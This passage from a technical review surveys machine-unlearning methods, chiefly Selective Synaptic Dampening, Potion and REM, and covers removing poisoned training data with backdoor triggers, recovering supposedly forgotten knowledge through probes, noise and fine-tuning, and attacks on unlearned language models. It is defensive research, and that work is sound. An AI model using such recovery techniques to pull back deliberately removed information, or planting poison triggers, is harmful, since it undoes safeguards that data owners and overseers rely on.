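| SSD | Goel and colleagues | 83.41 | 5.68 |
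| SSD | Potion | 87.52 | 3.76 |
| Loss-free SSD | Potion | 92.49 | 2.62 |
| Potion (plain length) | Potion | 93.72 | 1.41 |
| Retraining without the known poison | none | 40.68 | none |

Potion loses 4.27 points less accuracy than SSD did. The better search alone accounts for 1.92 of those points, and changing the importance score accounts for the other 2.35. Each change to the score removes a squaring step, which should make extreme ratios rarer. The results therefore fit the diagnosis but don't prove it, and Schoepf and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

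They call the original SSD "unusable in practice" for removing poison because accuracy sometimes dropped by as much as 20 points even after extensive tuning. The adaptive version doesn't help either, because it requires knowing how much data to forget, and an owner who has found only some of the poison doesn't know that.

Potion is less effective against some triggers than others. It healed 97.28% of the poison when a Vision Transformer had learned the white patch from a small set of photographs, but 80.78% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern spread over the whole picture. SSD with Potion's search healed 28.75% on the wave pattern, compared with 14.25% without unlearning. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that a trigger is harder to remove when it blends into the image.

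They didn't test wrong labels without a trigger, reasoning that a network has to memorise each such label separately, so the labels the owner knows about don't help find the rest. They argue that when all the wrong labels are known, this becomes an ordinary unlearning problem, and they cite the delivery predictions as evidence that SSD's approach works there.

### When the errors have nothing in common

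Schoepf's next paper, written during an internship at Google DeepMind, tested that claim on images. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, classify bad data by its discovery rate and by its regularity, meaning how much the bad examples resemble one another. A trigger is highly regular, because every poisoned image has the same patch and the same label. Randomly chosen wrong labels have low regularity, and two swapped classes lie in between. To put a number on regularity, they propose the score

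$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_n\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[\Pr\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\}) = y\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is a random set of $n$ corrupted examples and $f(\cdot\,; D)$ is a network trained on it. The score is the chance that the network would give $x$ its corrupted label $y$ without having seen that example. It is high for an image with a trigger, because other poisoned images teach the same rule, and low for a random wrong label.

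Schoepf and colleagues say that Potion relies on unwanted data being stored in a few places in the network. They consider this likely for a trigger but "unlikely to hold" for irregular errors, which share no features that would lead the network to store them together. SSD relies on the same assumption, so two of its three inventors, Schoepf and Brintrup, have now cast doubt on the idea behind their own method.

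The methods were tested on a ResNet-9 with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images, at three levels of regularity and ten discovery rates. Healing is accuracy on the corrupted images, measured against their correct labels, and utility is accuracy on clean test images. The combined score is the product of the two for each test, averaged across tests.

| Method | Healed (%) | Utility (%) | Combined score |
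|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 | 73.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98 | 86.97 | 55.50 |
| Retraining without the known errors | 53.61 | 90.46 | 48.52 |
| Potion | 49.39 | 53.06 | 36.16 |
| No unlearning | 35.33 | 89.94 | 31.72 |

Potion does well on triggers and badly on everything else, so on average it is barely better than doing nothing. On irregular errors it severely damages the network even when every error is known, which contradicts the earlier claim that the problem becomes an ordinary one once all the errors are found. The lack of a repair step can't be the only cause of this damage. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on the forget set, also has no repair step and used the same stopping threshold, but its utility stayed near 87%.

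The experiment didn't include SSD, because Potion had replaced it as the stronger method. Potion keeps lowering alpha until the known errors are gone. SSD with a fixed alpha might do less damage, but it would probably leave more errors in place.

These results don't show whether a network spreads a random wrong label across many parameters or stores it in a few, because the way SSD averages importance could cause the same failure even if each label had a few parameters of its own. Suppose a parameter has an importance of 100 for one mislabelled image and 1 for each of the other 49,999 images. If SSD must forget only that image, the ratio is almost 100, so SSD easily finds the parameter. If the image is one of 1,000 mislabelled images to forget, the parameter's average importance over the forget set is only about 1.1, and so is the ratio. A parameter with an importance of 100 for all 1,000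 images, as might happen if they shared a trigger, would still have a ratio of about 34.

Training can force a network to keep such errors in known places. Example-tied dropout, an earlier method tested in the REM experiments, gives each training example its own few neurons and switches them off after training. It scored 50.11 without an unlearning step, well above Potion. It removes random wrong labels but not triggers, which the network learns in its shared neurons like any other pattern.

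REM applies a similar idea to an already trained network. It adds new neurons, removes the known errors from the original part of the network, and then trains the whole network again on all the data. During this training, all the known errors pass through the same group of new neurons so that this group absorbs the corruption, including errors that nobody has found. REM then deletes this group of neurons. The scores in the table are for a network at half its usual size, which memorises fewer errors to begin with. At full size, REM scored 59.65 and Potion 37.13.

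REM lacks SSD's two distinguishing advantages, because the owner has to keep the whole training set and unlearning takes up to ten more passes through it, equal to a quarter of the original training.

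## Whether forgotten data can be recovered, and what is known about large models

Accuracy on the forget set shows only whether a network still gives the answers it was supposed to lose. Forgetting can mean four different things:

- The network stops giving the answer. Shown an aeroplane, it names something else.
- The network stops holding the information. Its internal features separate aeroplanes from other pictures no better than a retrained network's features do.
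- The network resists relearning. A little further training on aeroplanes doesn't quickly bring the old accuracy back.
- The answer stays lost when the owner later makes the network forget something else.

Foster and colleagues tested whether SSD stops a network from giving the answer. They also ran membership inference attacks, but these use only the network's outputs. The papers on the adaptive version and on Potion also measure success by outputs, so the evidence on the other three meanings comes from outside groups.

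### Slightly altered images

A network might fail to recognise a forgotten photograph yet recognise a copy with a little noise added. *The Unseen Threat* calls this residual knowledge and measures it with a ratio:

$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

Here $m$ is the unlearned network, $a$ is a retrained one, and $x'$ is a copy of image $x$ with random noise of size $\tau$. If the unlearned network labels 90 of 100 noisy copies correctly and the retrained one labels 60 correctly, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the unlearned network recognises more than it should, and a ratio below 1 suggests over-forgetting.

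The main test removed 2,000 aeroplane images, half of that class, from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. SSD's average ratio was below 1 even without noise, because it had over-forgotten. After SSD, the network misclassified 66.45% of the removed images, compared with 9.47% for a retrained network, which still had the other aeroplanes to learn from. Accuracy on test images was 88.59% after SSD and 93.30% after retraining.

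The paper's main finding, that over 7% of forgotten images leave such traces, comes from a different method, noisy gradient descent. But SSD may still leave such traces even though its average ratio is below 1, because individual images can have ratios above 1, and the paper counts those images only for two other methods.

SSD forgot too little when it was used to remove the whole aeroplane class. The network still classified 34.73% of the removed images correctly, while a retrained network classified none. SSD's error rate was therefore about two thirds in both tests, when it should have been 9% in the first and 100% in the second. The selection rule may explain the second failure. Alpha was 10 and the class made up a tenth of the data, and at those values almost no parameter can qualify.

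The results on ImageNet-100, a larger set of photographs, are hard to interpret. *The Unseen Threat* concludes that SSD fails to fully suppress the unwanted knowledge in a ResNet-50. But in the paper's table, SSD has an error rate of 90.15% on the removed images, compared with 12.62% for retraining, which looks like severe over-forgetting. The spread over three runs was about 14 points.

The paper also proves that an unlearned and a retrained network must disagree on some slightly altered inputs, even if the unlearning method is certified. The guarantee is weak, since with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$ it only ensures that the probability of such a disagreement near a given input is at least about 0.003%. The proof also assumes that the two networks agree on at most half of all possible inputs.

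### What the network still holds

A linear probe tests the information inside a network. The tester freezes everything except the final layer, trains a new final layer on all the data, including the forget set, and checks whether the forgotten classes come back. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, did this for several unlearning methods, but not for SSD. One of them, Random Label, trains the network on wrong labels for the forget set. It cut accuracy on forgotten classes to 1% or less in every row below, but the probe recovered much of it:

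| Classes removed | Probe accuracy, original (%) | Retrained (%) | Random Label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.02 | 77.35 | 92.49 |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.00 | 85.20 | 79.00 |
| 10 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.90 | 60.94 | 72.08 |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 66.08 | 30.36 | 57.82 |

The retrained networks had never seen the forgotten classes, but features learned from other pictures were good enough to tell many of them apart. A high probe score therefore doesn't prove that a network has retained information about those classes. The relevant measure is how far its score exceeds the retrained network's, which is 15 points in the first row and 27 in the last. For a single CIFAR-100 class, there is no excess.

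Gao and colleagues also applied Random Label to the final layer alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero, while accuracy on the other classes was 93.39%, close to the original 93.98%. The earlier layers were unchanged, so a network can score zero on a class and still keep all the features it learned from it. SSD can edit any layer, and how much information it removes depends on which layers contain the parameters it selects.

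Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, included SSD among the methods they evaluated. They score each layer by how much harder the forgotten class has become to separate from the rest, minus the accuracy lost on retained classes. Existing methods often scored near or below zero, which can mean either that the information survived or that the method damaged performance on the retained classes. They draw this conclusion about existing methods as a group, not about SSD specifically.

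Hatami and colleagues criticize SSD itself for reducing accuracy on the classes the model was meant to retain. It reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero on every dataset and network, but a ResNet18 then reached only 31.90% on the other CIFAR-100 classes, compared with 59.05% after retraining. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 25.51% and 53.12%. A Vision Transformer lost much less accuracy, with 45.91% compared with 50.18% after retraining on CIFAR-100, and no loss on Tiny-ImageNet. Hatami and colleagues used a slightly different dampening formula, but at their stated settings it multiplies a parameter at the threshold by 1/26 instead of 1/25, which is too small a difference to explain the damage.

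They also attacked the networks with small, deliberately chosen changes to the images. SSD's accuracy on the forgotten class stayed at 0.1% or below. However, such attacks are normally designed to cause mistakes, so this result is weak evidence about whether some other change would restore the right answer.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

*The Unseen Threat* is the only one of these papers to measure relearning after SSD. It counts the rounds of fine-tuning a network needs before its loss on the forget set is within 5% of the original network's loss.

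| Data removed | After SSD | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Half the aeroplanes, CIFAR-10 | 7.33 | 17.33 |
| All the aeroplanes, CIFAR-10 | 5.67 | 12.67 |
| Half of one class, small five-class set | 2.33 | 3.33 |

Any network can learn the forget set if it is fine-tuned on enough of it, so recovery alone doesn't show that SSD left information behind. A network retrained without the removed images provides a comparison when it is fine-tuned on them in the same way. On CIFAR-10, SSD's network needed less than half as many rounds as the retrained network, which suggests that it had kept some useful information.

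The evidence is thin, though, because each figure is an average of three runs, and in the first row the retrained network's result varied by 6.65 rounds. Relearning also took longer after SSD than after several other methods. It took one round after gradient ascent, but more than 30 after SCRUB, which trains a copy of the network to give different outputs from the original on the forget set. The retrained network learned the data faster than that, so SCRUB's network also differs from one that never saw the data.

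Unlike plain pruning, SSD can be reversed by anyone who has kept the importance scores. It multiplies each selected parameter by a number computed from those scores, so dividing by that number recovers the original value. An owner who wants to prevent this should delete the scores for the forget set along with the data.

### One request after another

Deletion requests arrive over time, and Foster and colleagues, who warned in 2023 that SSD could handle only a finite number of them, did not say how many. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, made three requests in a row, each to forget three classes or three people. The table shows SSD's accuracy on the classes or people that should remain:

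| Data and network | First request (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Retrained, after third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 68.49 | 53.80 | 37.89 | 77.20 |
| VGGFace2 faces, ResNet-50 | 85.49 | 23.22 | 1.98 | 96.67 |

On the faces, the network was unusable after the second request. By the third request, the CIFAR-100 results had a spread of about 30 points across three runs. In a third test, a Vision Transformer sorted faces by age group and had to forget 20 people at a time. Its average accuracy on the remaining training data stayed at about 64% throughout, compared with almost 100% for retraining. Accuracy varied across the three runs with a spread of 42 points, which suggests that one run collapsed at the first request and the other two barely changed.

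Park and colleagues tuned every method on the first request and then kept the settings fixed. This puts SSD at a disadvantage, because the right alpha depends on what the network has learned, and each request changes the network. An owner who searched for a new alpha each time would probably get better results, but would also need to recompute the importance scores, since the stored ones were computed before the network's first edit. Recomputing them requires the training data, which SSD was supposed to let the owner discard.

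Park and colleagues also looked for forgotten classes that became recognisable again. This happened with SalUn, which retrains selected parameters on random labels, but not with SSD. With SalUn, accuracy on forgotten people rose from 0.67% to 37.75% after the second request. On CIFAR-100, the averages and spreads are consistent with SSD forgetting completely in two runs and leaving about 18% accuracy in the third. The remaining accuracy hardly changed after the second request.

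Hatami and colleagues went further and removed nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes from a five-layer network, one at a time. SSD gave these results:

| Request | Class to forget | Accuracy on that class (%) | Average over all classes forgotten so far (%) | Accuracy on remaining classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aeroplane | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.4 |
| 2 | Car | 42.3 | 21.2 | 70.8 |
| 3 | Bird | 4.2 | 15.4 | 72.9 |
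| 4 | Cat | 37.8 | 20.0 | 77.4 |
| 5 | Deer | 58.3 | 27.9 | 81.0 |
| 6 | Dog | 94.1 | 38.9 | 77.8 |
| 7 | Frog | 98.2 | 47.4 | 70.9 |
| 8 | Horse | 85.4 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| 9 | Ship | 71.4 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The average rises because SSD mostly failed to remove the later classes, and by the sixth request it was forgetting hardly anything new. The knowledge it had already removed did not return. The first six classes averaged 38.9% after the sixth request, and the figures imply that they still averaged 38.9% after the seventh.

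This is the opposite of the failure that Park and colleagues found on faces, where SSD forgot every requested person but ruined the network. The size of the requests may partly explain the difference. Three faces out of 100 are a small share of the data, while one CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of it, which makes it harder for parameters to meet SSD's selection rule. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the first CIFAR-10 request succeeded.

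### Time and memory

SSD is fast on small networks. Unlearning took 120 seconds on a ResNet with 11 million parameters and 656 seconds on a Vision Transformer with 85 million, so a network nearly eight times as large took about five and a half times as long.

SSD compares two sets of importance scores, each with one score per parameter, so its memory use grows in proportion to model size. For a language model with 70 billion parameters, at four bytes per score, each set takes 280 GB. Together they take 560 GB, the full memory of fourteen 40 GB graphics cards. The model itself needs another 140 GB at two bytes per parameter.

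This is a lot of memory, but it needn't rule SSD out. Adam, a standard training algorithm, also keeps two extra numbers per parameter, so an organisation that trained such a model with Adam has already needed similar space. The selection rule treats each parameter separately, so the owner could keep the scores on disk and process one layer at a time.

Potion ran out of memory when applied to a Vision Transformer on a 40 GB card. If the network had 85 million parameters, one set of scores would take up only 0.34 GB, too little to explain the failure. The intermediate results needed to compute gradients are a more likely cause.

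Computing time is probably the greater obstacle. SSD needs a pass over the full training data to compute its scores, and each step of that pass takes about as long as a training step. The CIFAR-10 networks in *The Unseen Threat* trained for 137 passes, so one more adds less than 1%. Large language models typically see most of their training text only once or a few times, so one more pass could take nearly as long as training the model again. Computing the scores on a sample would be faster but would add errors, and Schoepf and colleagues suspect that small errors in these scores already make SSD select the wrong parameters.

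### Language models

No published study seems to have tested SSD on a language model that generates text. The closest test, by Safa and colleagues, used a classifier of Arabic hotel reviews, which only chooses a rating. The evidence on language models therefore comes from other unlearning methods, mostly ones that fine-tune the model.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether forgotten facts could be recovered without teaching them to the model again. They divided the facts to be forgotten into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group would not help with the other. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning hadn't supplied those answers, the model must still have contained them.

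Gao and colleagues cite earlier work with similar results in image generators, where fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated pictures brought erased concepts back. Those pictures are unlikely to have taught the generator the concepts, which suggests that it had retained them.

Microsoft Research also found that unlearning methods based on fine-tuning offered little protection. Attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against a language model with no unlearning, and between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time after unlearning with these methods.

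These percentages can't be applied to SSD, because it changes a network differently. Fine-tuning can suppress an answer through small changes to many parameters, leaving the stored information largely intact, and a little more fine-tuning can undo the suppression. SSD removes most of the value of each parameter it selects, and nobody can simply reverse that without the importance scores. If the network stored the unwanted information only in those parameters, that information should be harder to recover after SSD than after fine-tuning.

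But SSD leaves almost all the other parameters unchanged, including any that hold part of the same information. On CIFAR-10, the SSD networks relearned aeroplanes in less than half the time that retrained networks needed, which suggests that some of the information remained. A language model has many more parameters and may store the same fact in several places, which could make a copy more likely to survive. SSD is therefore likely to be vulnerable to recovery in language models too, though nobody has measured how vulnerable it is.
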